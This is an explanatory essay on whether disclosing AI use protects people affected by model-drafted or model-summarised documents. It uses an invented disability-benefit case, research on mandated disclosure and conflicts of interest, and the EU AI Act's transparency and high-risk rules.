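# Does disclosing AI use protect people when a model drafts or summarises the document?

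## What it means to disclose that a model helped write a document

Large language models, programs that generate text from instructions and source material, now write first drafts and summaries of police reports, case files, patient messages, news stories and court papers. A person then signs the result or makes the decision. The usual safeguard is *disclosure*, which means telling someone that a model helped produce the document. Much of its purpose is to protect the *affected person*, someone whose rights, money, health or reputation depends on the document, such as a suspect, a claimant or a patient. Whether it does so depends on details that are easier to see in a specific case, so an invented example comes first.

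### An interview, a summary and a refusal

Dennis Oakes, a former warehouse worker with a bad back, applies for a disability benefit. He qualifies if, on most days, he cannot walk 100 metres. A caseworker interviews him by telephone for forty minutes while software records and transcribes the call. When she asks about walking, Oakes tells her that he can get to the shop on a good day. The shop is about 200 metres away, he has to sit on a wall halfway, and he suffers for it the day after. He thinks he has one good day a week, but says it's hard to say.

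A language model then receives the transcript, with an instruction to summarise it under the scheme's headings. Similar products are already used in office meetings. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes software that records, transcribes and summarises a conversation and can deliver the recap within seconds.

The summary of Oakes's interview is 24 sentences long. The first one under "Mobility" reads: "Mr Oakes walks to his local shop, a distance of about 200 metres." It leaves out the good days and the wall. The summary opens with what he can do and puts his pain near the end, as something he "reports". According to another sentence, he manages it with over-the-counter tablets, which he never mentioned.

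The caseworker has eleven more files to get through. She corrects the year of an operation, changes "admits that he still drives" to "still drives", and signs. Relying on the summary, she finds that Oakes can walk more than 100 metres, and he gets a letter refusing the claim because he told the interviewer that he walks 200 metres to the shop. Oakes remembers saying something like that and assumes he put it badly, but he asks for a second look anyway. A different official opens the file, finds a tidy summary with a colleague's signature on it, and confirms the refusal. Nobody plays the recording of the interview, which is stored on a server throughout.

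### Deciding and drafting

The model did not decide Oakes's claim. A model decides when its output settles the outcome by itself, as when a program rejects every claim below some score and no official reviews them. It drafts or summarises when it produces text that a person then uses. Public bodies rely on this difference when they defend their systems. A spokesperson for Britain's Department for Work and Pensions told The Independent that AI does not replace human judgement, that a caseworker always decides on a benefit award, and that anyone who disagrees can appeal. An official could truthfully say all of that about Oakes's claim.

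This distinction is hard to maintain, though, and lawyers and governments have drawn it differently. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, reserves the term for significant decisions about a person in which no human has any meaningful involvement. The law firm Burges Salmon says that, for involvement to be meaningful under the draft, the reviewer must step in while the decision can still change, have the power to alter it, understand the system and its limits, and take account of the relevant data. Oakes's caseworker easily meets the first two requirements and perhaps the third. The fourth is harder to meet, because the model picked the facts she took into account.

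*Human review* ordinarily means less than this. A person reads, and may change, a model's draft before anyone uses it. The caseworker did review the summary, but she also showed *over-reliance*, which means accepting a model's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. Five minutes with the recording would have revealed the error. Signing quickly does no harm when the summary is accurate, which is partly why the habit is so easy to acquire.

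Canada's federal government uses a much broader definition. Under its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is partly automated whenever a system contributes to it, even if only by giving an officer information. One of the guide's examples is a summary of client information for officers determining eligibility, so the definition clearly covers Oakes's case.

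Under European law, it matters how heavily the human relies on the machine. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payments. The bank decides on the loan, but the court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court relied on the German court's account that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A summary is harder to classify than a score, because Oakes's summary recommended nothing and his caseworker could honestly say that she had weighed it freely.

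The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), on which systems the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, offer a more useful distinction. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's care application is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision, even though the handler remains responsible for it. A writing assistant that polishes a manager's promotion reports falls under an exception if the manager has already settled the ratings and drafted the reasons. In these examples, when the model is used matters more than how much text it produces. A summary comes before the judgement and supplies material for it, unlike polishing, which comes after.

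### How a draft shapes the outcome

The omission did the most harm of any error in Oakes's summary. What the summary does say about the shop is nearly true. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), on model-written summaries of financial documents, treats summarising as selection and counts selective omission as a bias in its own right. Omissions are also the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch, because checking each sentence of the summary against the transcript doesn't show her what was left out.

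The effects of order and emphasis are harder to notice. A reader who learns about the driving and the shop first is likely to take the pain as a qualification. The wording also presents Oakes's abilities as facts and his limits as claims, because he "walks" but "reports" pain. Hopkins, in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, describes summaries that smooth over hesitation or turn uncertainty into confident administrative language, and he points out that a record can mislead in this way without containing a factual error. The tablets, by contrast, are invented, and they suggest a mild complaint.

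Some of this also happens when a tired human takes notes. A model's summary differs in kind because the official usually heard the interview, while the model works from the transcript and writes new text. Johari (2026), writing on asylum law, contrasts retrieval tools, which bring up existing content, with generative models, which reconstruct testimony as new text. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion on two tools in the British asylum system, likewise objects that the tools create new text instead of indexing the source, and that they may filter out crucial information.

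The *first draft* is the model's 24 sentences before anyone changed them. The version in the file has *mixed authorship*, meaning that some of its words or ideas come from a person and some from a model. Readers can't tell which are which. This especially worries Hopkins, because a corrected file looks the same as one that needed no correction, so an organisation can mistake a poor tool used by careful staff for a reliable one. It also matters to Oakes, because the signature covers all 24 sentences but only two contain the caseworker's own wording.

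Oakes was the one person who would have spotted both the missing wall and the invented tablets at a glance, without playing any recording, but he never saw the summary.

### Who learns what, and when

Suppose the benefits office resolves to be open about its software. It still has to choose whom to tell.

- The reader, meaning anyone who uses the document. The caseworker knows about the model already, but the second official may not. A disclosure that a reader can see on or beside the document is a *label*.
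- The affected person, who is often not a reader at all. British asylum claimants are in much the same position as Oakes. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, observes that they may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary that the decision-maker reads. According to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), nobody tells them that officials are using AI in their case.
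- A court or tribunal, if Oakes appeals. A judge may be able to call for the recording more easily than he can.
- A regulator, or the public through a register of government AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), on Canada's register, warns that partial disclosure of this type can look like accountability while offering affected individuals little insight into how decisions are made or how to challenge a harm.
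- A machine. A *mark* is a machine-readable sign of AI involvement that readers do not see. A *watermark* is a mark in the text itself, which the model's operator makes by letting a secret key steer the model's word choices.

Any of these may have a *provenance record* behind it, which is stored information on how the document was made, such as signed file metadata, an edit log or a saved first draft. Hopkins argues that a log of AI use is not enough unless people can later separate the model's wording from the reviewer's. He wants public bodies to keep the source and the first draft, and to show who changed what. Where no record exists, an outsider can use an *AI-text detector*, a program that estimates from wording alone, without a key, whether a model wrote a text. A detector might well flag Oakes's summary, but it could not show that the wall was missing from it.

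A disclosure can state only that someone used AI, or it can also say where, how much, and from what source material. Where AI was used matters a good deal to Oakes. A person may have typed his refusal letter from a template. The statement "We wrote this letter without AI" would then be accurate but wouldn't help him, because the model was used on the document before the letter.

How much a model helped is difficult to put into words. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) divides involvement into how replaceable the model's contribution was, how intentionally the writer used it, and how directly the writer adopted the result. The benefits summary gets mixed results on these measures. The caseworker could have written it herself, and the software probably produced it without her asking, but she kept nearly all of it unchanged. *What Shapes Writers'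 Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) adds other distinctions, such as whether the writer used the model for ideas or only for spelling. Rules tend to be blunter. For example, the EU's duty to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest no longer applies after human review, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice' to help label content* (2026).

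What Oakes can do with a disclosure depends on when he receives it. If he hears about the model before the interview, he can speak more carefully and ask for a copy of the summary. If he hears after the summary is written but before the decision, he can correct the summary. If he hears only once the letter has arrived, the file has already been signed and he can only *contest*, that is, challenge the document or the decision through a correction, complaint, appeal or cross-examination.

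### The steps from disclosure to protection

Suppose, finally, that the refusal letter ended with the line "We use AI tools to help prepare some of our documents." That line would protect Oakes only if six things were all true.

1. Someone makes the disclosure. A template can print the line every time, whereas a caseworker who must add it by hand may forget or prefer not to.
2. Oakes notices it. He is reading for the verdict, and the line sits below the office's opening hours.
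3. He understands it. "AI tools" could mean a spelling checker, or a computer that turned him down, and neither reading is right.
4. It tells him something about this document. "Some of our documents" does not. He needs to learn that a model summarised his interview and that the sentence about the shop came from there.
5. He can act. That takes sight of the summary, access to the recording, a deadline he can meet and possibly someone to help him write.
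6. Acting changes the result. If the second official consults only the summary, Oakes has contested a document and the office has checked it against itself.

The steps adapt an older account of disclosure. In *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), Fung, Weil and colleagues examined laws that force organisations to publish facts about themselves, such as nutrition labels and the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County must display in their windows. They describe a cycle in which a rule produces new information, users take it in and change what they do, and the discloser notices and responds. A diner who sees a C in the window can eat elsewhere, and the restaurant loses business. Oakes has no other benefits office to go to, so he can't put pressure on this one by leaving. The last two steps of his cycle therefore need an institution that has to answer him. *Regulating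 for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets out what that requires: people must know that they can contest a decision and how, someone must have a duty to respond to substantial points, and a prompt, impartial reconsideration must be able to end in a remedy.

Research on safety warnings uses a similar chain. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* describes a model in which a warning has to pass through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation before it affects behaviour, and any stage can block it. Beliefs and motivation matter in Oakes's case too, because he might understand the line perfectly and still see no point in writing back.

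All six steps have to hold, so modest losses at each one add up. If each step held for 80% of people, independently of the others, only about 26% would get through all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because someone who notices a label is probably more likely to understand it.

People other than Oakes can act on the disclosure. A tribunal that learns a model was used can go back to the recording, and a charity that learns of it can challenge the whole system. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) calls this second route collective contestation, for cases where an individual challenge is not possible. The office may also take more care because it expects somebody to look. Fung and colleagues note that organisations often anticipate the public's reaction instead of waiting for it.

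A better notice could read, "A language model summarised your interview. We enclose the summary. Tell us within 14 days if anything is wrong or missing, and an official will listen to the recording before we decide." This satisfies most of the list, but only the first sentence discloses AI use. The others give the person the summary, time to respond, and a commitment that an official will check the recording if they report a problem.

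Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from studies that test one or two of these steps at a time. Audits and surveys examine whether anyone discloses at all, and experiments on readers test whether people notice a label and how they interpret it. Technical work on measuring and marking mixed text examines how much a disclosure can truthfully convey about a particular document. For the last two steps, we can look to police forces, asylum offices and courts that already use model-generated drafts.

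## Arguments for and against disclosure as protection

People ask for disclosure for different reasons. Some think the benefits office owes Oakes the information whether or not he can use it. Others hope disclosure will get the decision on his claim corrected, or make the office more careful with the next claimant. An objection to one of these reasons may not apply to the others.

### Reasons to disclose

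Of the reasons for disclosure, respect for the person depends least on results. Oakes thinks an official listened to him and wrote down what mattered, and the office lets him go on thinking so. Medical ethicists have debated a similar silence between doctor and patient. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning...*, cites Frank Ursin and co-authors, for whom saying nothing about such a system "may amount to a form of deceit". Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse these systems, based on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. Patients cannot use the right to refuse if they don't know about the systems. Hatherley replies that people have rational concerns about a great deal of modern medicine and cannot claim a right to refuse all of it. However, he is disputing only that a doctor who stays silent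 does wrong, and he does not ask whether telling the patient would be better. Respect seems a good enough reason to print the line on Oakes's letter, but it gives little reason to expect the line to protect him, because an office can be fully candid and still refuse a valid claim.

Disclosure might also make readers usefully sceptical. If the second official knew that a model wrote the summary, they might rely on it less. According to Cain's *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation on advisers with conflicts of interest, this works only if the reader can estimate how far the disclosed problem has distorted the information and correct for it, and if the disclosure itself does no further damage. Even the estimate is hard in Oakes's case, because the label doesn't show whether the model erred for or against him, or in which sentence. A reader who discounts the whole summary equally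 will also discount the true sentence about his pain.

Knowing the direction of the error may not help much either. Cain describes an experiment in which he and Don Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read a warning that the person behind the suggestion wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others read that the number was random, or that its source might have been trying to push them one way or another. The last of these warnings is the closest to "AI can make mistakes". The students' answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. A later paper, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), reports a similar result for labelled policy messages.

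The hope that disclosure will lead people to contest more is easier to defend. Oakes assumed he had explained himself badly on the telephone. If he had known that software worded the sentence about the shop, he would have had another explanation for it and a reason to ask for the recording.

Others hope that disclosure will change how institutions behave even if the public ignores it. The best evidence for this is California's Proposition 65, which makes companies warn people about products containing harmful levels of about 900 listed chemicals. Critics have long complained that there are too many warnings for shoppers to care. Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows* reports that Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues conducted 32 interviews with large retailers and manufacturers for a study published in February 2025. Ohayon concludes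 in Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* that the warnings may affect companies more than consumers. Environmental Health News' *California law is pushing companies to ditch toxic chemicals* reports that nearly 80% of the companies surveyed had reformulated products to avoid the warnings.

Proposition 65 is a weaker argument for AI labels than it seems. A manufacturer can avoid its warning by reducing the chemical below a threshold, so the rule rewards safer products. A benefits office has to label its summaries whenever it uses a model, whatever the error rate, so it can't avoid the label by making them more accurate. It can only stop using the model or stop disclosing that it does. A label that an office could remove by passing an accuracy audit would create pressure to improve, as Proposition 65 does.

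Finally, disclosure may help people who act on others' behalf. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, and for benefit decisions that audience is likely to be welfare lawyers, auditors and journalists. A charity that sees the same disclosure on 300 refusal letters can ask how often anyone checks a summary against the recording, without any of the claimants having to act. This seems the best of the five reasons, but it doesn't require 1,000 labels. One public statement that the office uses a model to summarise interviews would alert the charity just as well, and the office's audit results would help it far more.

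### Mandated disclosure and its critics

The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* against the whole technique of requiring one party to give another standard information. They found several hundred statutes that do this in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They say disclosure rarely works because it requires lawmakers, disclosers and readers to succeed at a long series of unlikely tasks.

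One problem they describe is overload. The warnings that American police give suspects about their rights average 96 words and run to as many as 408, while Richard Rogers, whose research they cite, says listeners can process fewer than 75. Another problem is accumulation, because lawmakers consider each notice separately but the person who receives it has to read all the others too.

Critics of disclosure also describe harms. A court may strike out an oppressive contract term that a seller hid, but the seller has a defence if it disclosed the term on the proper form. Lawmakers who have required a notice may feel they have dealt with the problem and not pursue harder remedies. Disclosure mostly benefits educated and well-off people, because they can make use of it. Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

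*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider go too far and ignore many situations where mandatory disclosure often seems to work. The two professors had already accepted in 2010 that hygiene grades in restaurant windows seem to have influenced diners and improved kitchens. They expect such successes to be rare, because few complicated matters can be reduced to a single grade and lawmakers keep adding to the simple notices that do work.

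Much of their case depends on the reader being a novice. A patient choosing between surgery and radiation, or a borrower comparing mortgages, gets facts that only an expert can put in context. The same is true of a line about "AI tools", which Oakes has no way to interpret. But the expertise problem mostly doesn't apply to the summary itself, because Oakes would be reading 24 sentences about his own life, and he knows more than anyone about his walk to the shop. The point about inequality still holds, since some claimants read with difficulty or are too ill to go through a document.

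Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* raises a different worry, that people who can see a system may still be unable to control it. It lists ten limits of transparency as a way of governing algorithms, several of which apply to drafted documents. Exposure changes little if an organisation is powerful enough to wait out the criticism. Transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. An organisation can also disclose so much that people can't find the important part, as when it answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. A benefits office could do this to Oakes by posting him the full transcript of a forty-minute call without marking which sentences mattered.

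Ananny and Crawford prefer to look across a system, at its people, software and institutional practices together, rather than inside one component. For the benefits office, that means asking how many files a caseworker has to clear in an afternoon and whether the second official ever opens a recording. Either answer would probably explain more about Oakes's refusal than the name of the model would.

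In the medical debate, Hatherley fears that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to shield themselves from accountability, because a patient who accepts a risk takes on some of the responsibility for it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, distinguish tools that a patient can choose, such as a mental health chatbot, from those built into the clinic, such as an automatic alert for sepsis. Telling patients about the alert does not lower the standard of accuracy it has to meet, and patients cannot assess or repair its faults. A benefits summary is like the alert because Oakes cannot choose a different summariser, so knowing about the model shouldn't count as accepting its mistakes.

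### Advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest

In an experiment with jars of coins, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found evidence that disclosure can make the discloser behave worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, gives a fuller account. They recruited 147 students and made each one either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for around ten seconds and then guessed its value, earning more for more accurate guesses.

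The experimenters varied how advisers were paid. In one group, advisers also earned more when guesses were accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of these two groups were not told of the conflict, while those in the other read about it in bold 14-point type directly under the suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average result | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
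|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between guess and advice | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. Estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more, a change that was not statistically significant. Their errors grew significantly, and their pay fell, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off.

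That near-perfect average points to a flaw in the design, because people tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice sometimes moved their estimates closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser stayed with one estimator for four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. On average, advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who disclosed their conflict suggested $255,394. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure affected each side's earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

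Cain and colleagues offer two explanations, which *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined. In strategic exaggeration, the adviser expects the listener to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate. In moral licensing, the adviser feels less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Later findings are mixed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some laboratory experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften the perverse effects, but argue that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a reputation to protect and again found that disclosure can make things worse. They add that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary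 where advisers compete for clients, though such competition does little to help someone who cannot choose a caseworker.

### Whether the result applies to someone who signs an AI draft

Unlike these advisers, Oakes's caseworker has no reason to slant the file further to outweigh his doubts, because nobody pays her more for a refusal. The advisers' strategic exaggeration has no obvious counterpart in an office like hers unless it rewards staff for turning claims down.

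Moral licensing might still occur in another form. She is tempted to save time, and if she thinks that the letter mentions AI and that he can always appeal, she may feel less need to spend five minutes with the recording. This is a conjecture, because the coin-jar experiment measured what advisers suggested, not how hard they looked at the jar. The effect also depends on her having the label in mind when she signs. If a template adds the line after she has closed the file, it probably does not affect how she reads the summary.

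A disclosure that she has to write herself could have the opposite effect. If the form asks which sentences she compared with the recording, she can't skip the check without admitting it or lying. Some workers already want this kind of detail from colleagues. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a survey of workers, found that 118 respondents (11.9%) wanted to know how much AI had contributed as well as that someone had used it. Forty-eight (4.8%) said that naming AI was not enough, and that senders should identify the sources and claims they had checked and what remained unresolved.

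The estimators' side of the experiment applies more easily to AI disclosure. They knew which way the adviser's interest would push the advice and still corrected too little. The second official in Oakes's case would have less information to correct with, because a model's mistake has no motive that would help the official guess its direction.

### When every letter carries the same label

A worked example shows how much a label can do for one person. All its numbers are invented. An office makes 1,000 decisions, and in 50 of them an error in the summary changed the result. Every letter carries the same label. A claimant who reads it learns that a model was involved, but the same is true of everyone else, so the chance of being among the 50 stays at 5%. In the notation of probability:

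P(error | label) = P(label | error) × P(error) / P(label) = 1 × 0.05 / 1 = 0.05

Contesting takes time and trouble worth 100 to the claimant, and winning is worth 1,000. Since the chance of an error is 5%, the expected gain is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is less than 100. Nobody contests, so all 50 errors stand. The office receives no complaints and may well conclude that its summaries are accurate.

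Now the office encloses the summary and the passages of the interview behind it. Checking the summary against the passages costs 10 and finds an error, if there is one, 80% of the time. Only people who find an error go on to contest, and each of them gains 1,000 − 100 = 900. The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.8 × 900 − 10 = 26, so everyone checks, and they find 40 of the 50 errors. The office also gets 40 complaints that show where its summaries go wrong.

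A label carries information if it appears on only some letters. Suppose the office uses the model for 300 of the 1,000 letters, and 36 of the 50 errors are in those 300. A labelled letter then has a 12% chance of containing an error, against 2% for the rest, and the expected gain from contesting it is 0.12 × 1,000 − 100 = 20. All 300 labelled claimants contest, though 264 of their letters contain no error. This crude signal disappears as the office extends the model to the other 700 letters.

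In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) reach a related conclusion about content platforms. In their formal model, requiring creators to disclose AI use is the platform's best policy only when AI content is valuable but not dominant and its cost savings are moderate. However, they model a platform's profit and viewers who value labelled content less, so their result is at most a parallel to the case of drafted or summarised documents.

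### What the example assumes

The check is still worthwhile over a fairly wide range of numbers. These are the limits when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Figure | Value in the example | The check pays only if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | 10 | below 36 |
| Share of errors that the check finds | 80% | above about 22% |
| Share of decisions with a harmful error | 5% | above about 1.4% |
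| Chance that a justified contest succeeds | 100% | above 35% |

The cost of checking varies most from person to person. Ten may be right for Oakes, who would spot the missing wall at once. For someone who needs an interpreter, or whose illness affects concentration, the cost could easily be above 36, and they would rationally leave the envelope alone. The last row depends on the office. If the second official consults only the summary, more than 65% of justified complaints may fail, and then enclosing the evidence doesn't help either.

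The example also leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly alarmed 10% of people with sound summaries, the value per claimant would fall from 26 to 16.5. The office would receive 95 unfounded complaints alongside the 40 valid ones, which a small appeals team might find hard to handle.

Treating all 1,000 claimants as alike is a larger simplification, because people know whether they won. If the 50 errors all fell among 250 refusals, a refused claimant would have a 20% chance of being affected by one. Contesting would then be worth 200 − 100 = 100, even without a label or a summary. But real claimants rarely know such rates, and may blame themselves as Oakes did. They would learn more from a notice giving the office's measured error rate for refusals than from the words "AI tools".

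If the office improved its summaries until only 1% of decisions contained a harmful error, which is below the error-rate limit, the check would be worth 0.01 × 0.8 × 900 − 10 = −2.8, and claimants would sensibly stop checking. Ten people in every 1,000 would still get the wrong result, and the office or an outside auditor would have to compare summaries with recordings to find them.

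## What current law requires, and the exemption for human review

In practice, the law partly determines what the benefits office tells Oakes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, so suppose that Oakes lives in an EU country. Article 50 covers disclosure of AI-produced content, whatever the content is for. Articles 26 and 86 cover disclosure about systems that help make decisions about people, but only if the system counts as high-risk.

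### Marks and labels under Article 50

Article 50 divides its duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. Here the provider is the firm that sells the summarising software, and the deployer is the benefits office.

Article 50(2) requires the provider to put a machine-readable mark on the system's output and to ensure that people can detect it. The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, and output that does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), software can correct grammar, translate a text or transcribe a conversation without marking the result. A summary needs a mark, because the Commission counts summarising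 as a change of meaning. The provider must therefore mark the summary of Oakes's interview but not the transcript.

The mark does little to help Oakes. The provider must offer a way to check for it, with a result that people can read, but Oakes has never had the text he would need to check. The caseworker has the text, but she already knows that a model wrote it. According to the European Commission, providers need not record a text's full history, so the mark may not show which words the caseworker changed.

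Software that does the same damage might not need a mark, because the guidelines exclude systems that extract and structure data for internal analysis without summarising it. If the software had filled in a form with "Walking distance: 200 metres" instead of writing 24 sentences, that could well count as extraction, and the form would still leave out the wall.

An office might also point to a narrow exception for business applications whose output stays inside the organisation. The output must be strictly technical, seen only by a limited, pre-defined group of staff, and not meant for outsiders. The summary arguably satisfies the last two conditions. But the European Commission's examples include engineering designs and maintenance instructions, and a description of a man's back pain is hardly technical. The examples also include "internal documentation processes", which an office could cite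 in its favour.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, says the other transparency duties got no extension. If the office bought its software in the spring and the caseworker interviewed Oakes in October, the summary could lawfully have been unmarked.

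Article 50(4) requires visible labels on text, but only when a deployer publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets "published" as available to a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers, which excludes an organisation's internal texts and private correspondence. The office therefore does not have to label the summary, which is internal, or the refusal letter, which is correspondence. Article 50(1), which requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, does not help Oakes either, because he spoke to a caseworker, and staff may also send model-written replies without a notice if they have properly reviewed them.

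Several documents could come out of one claim, and the rules treat them differently.

| Document | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the interview | No | No |
| Model's summary of the interview | Yes | No, because it is internal |
| Refusal letter typed from a template | No | No |
| Refusal letter drafted by a model | Yes | No, because it is private correspondence |
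| Machine translation of that letter | No | No |
| Web article by the office on who qualifies, drafted by a model | Yes | Yes, unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

The only visible label in the table is on the document that matters least to Oakes. This makes sense because Article 50 is aimed at deception and misinformation, and a public website can mislead far more people than a case file. But it also makes Article 50 poorly suited to protecting people from a bad summary. If the mark was missing, Oakes could complain to the national regulator, and the provider could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but this would not reopen his claim.

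### What counts as human review

The exemption in the last row of the table has two conditions. Someone must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission says the reviewer must know the subject, deliberately examine the substance, and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling, giving cursory approval, or merely having an editorial policy is not enough. The exemption lapses if a model rewrites part of an article after an editor has signed it off. Readers must also be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

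Oakes's caseworker probably failed this standard, because she made two corrections but did not check the sentence on which the claim depended. A newspaper that handled an AI summary of a town council decision in the same way would have to label the summary.

Deployers can show that they meet the conditions by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June. The code also offers a standard EU icon for labels, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). Signatories promise to have policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and media companies may rely on their existing procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations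 for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. Regulators will therefore focus on whether signatories follow it.

A regulator could ask a signatory for its policy. It would be much harder for the regulator to establish whether an editor checked a particular article against its sources, and a reader has no way to do so.

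### When a drafting tool counts as high-risk

The rules on high-risk systems would do more for Oakes. Article 26(11) requires deployers of most such systems, including those used for public benefits, to inform people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty has no exemption for human review, so the caseworker's signature would not remove it. Article 86 gives people adversely affected by such a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Oakes would learn that a model had summarised his interview. He would not necessarily receive the summary, but he would know to ask for it if the explanation of the model's role were honest.

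The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits. However, Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can meet this condition by performing only a narrow procedural task or a task that merely prepares for the assessment.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems contain an example very close to Oakes's case. The software transcribes a conversation between a case handler and a benefits applicant, then writes a summary for use in the eligibility decision. The Commission places the software within the high-risk use but exempts it as long as the case handler is present during the conversation and able to check the summary, so that the summary supports the decision without being decisive.

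"Able to check" is a weak condition. Oakes's caseworker was on the call and could have played the recording, so under the draft's wording the system would probably be exempt. The office would then owe Oakes no notice under Article 26(11) and no explanation under Article 86. The draft is stricter about software that summarises medical reports for healthcare benefits. There the exemption depends on a case handler who *must* review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If the interview example had the same wording, a system would qualify only if its users had to go back to what the applicant said.

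The example is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. The European Commission wants the exceptions read narrowly, and it would not treat software as procedural if it sorted material into "useful" and "less useful" for the assessor. A model that reduces forty minutes to 24 sentences makes that judgement hundreds of times, although it never prints the labels. Preparatory tasks are supposed to carry very little risk for the assessment that follows, yet the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 class a summary as a substantial change to its source. Strictly speaking, these positions don't contradict each other, because the Article 50 test is about changes to the text and the preparatory-task test is about effects on the decision. In Oakes's case, though, the change to the text decided the claim.

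A lawyer for Oakes might still get the system classified as high-risk in three ways. First, the second official was not on the call and confirmed the refusal from the summary alone. If the provider intended its summaries for officials like him, the system falls outside the Commission's example. Second, the Commission assesses connected components together, so a summariser that feeds a tool for recommending outcomes would lose its exemption. Third, a system can never use the exemption if it profiles people, which means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects such as their health or movements. This argument is harder to win with "walks to his local shop", which reports something Oakes said, than with "has moderate mobility", which is an assessment.

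In practice the lawyer would be arguing against a judgement the provider had already made. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider that considers its system exempt under the amended Act documents its assessment before selling the system, registers the system, and shows the documentation to national authorities if they ask. The classification depends on the use the provider intends, not on how quickly a caseworker signs, which the provider may not know.

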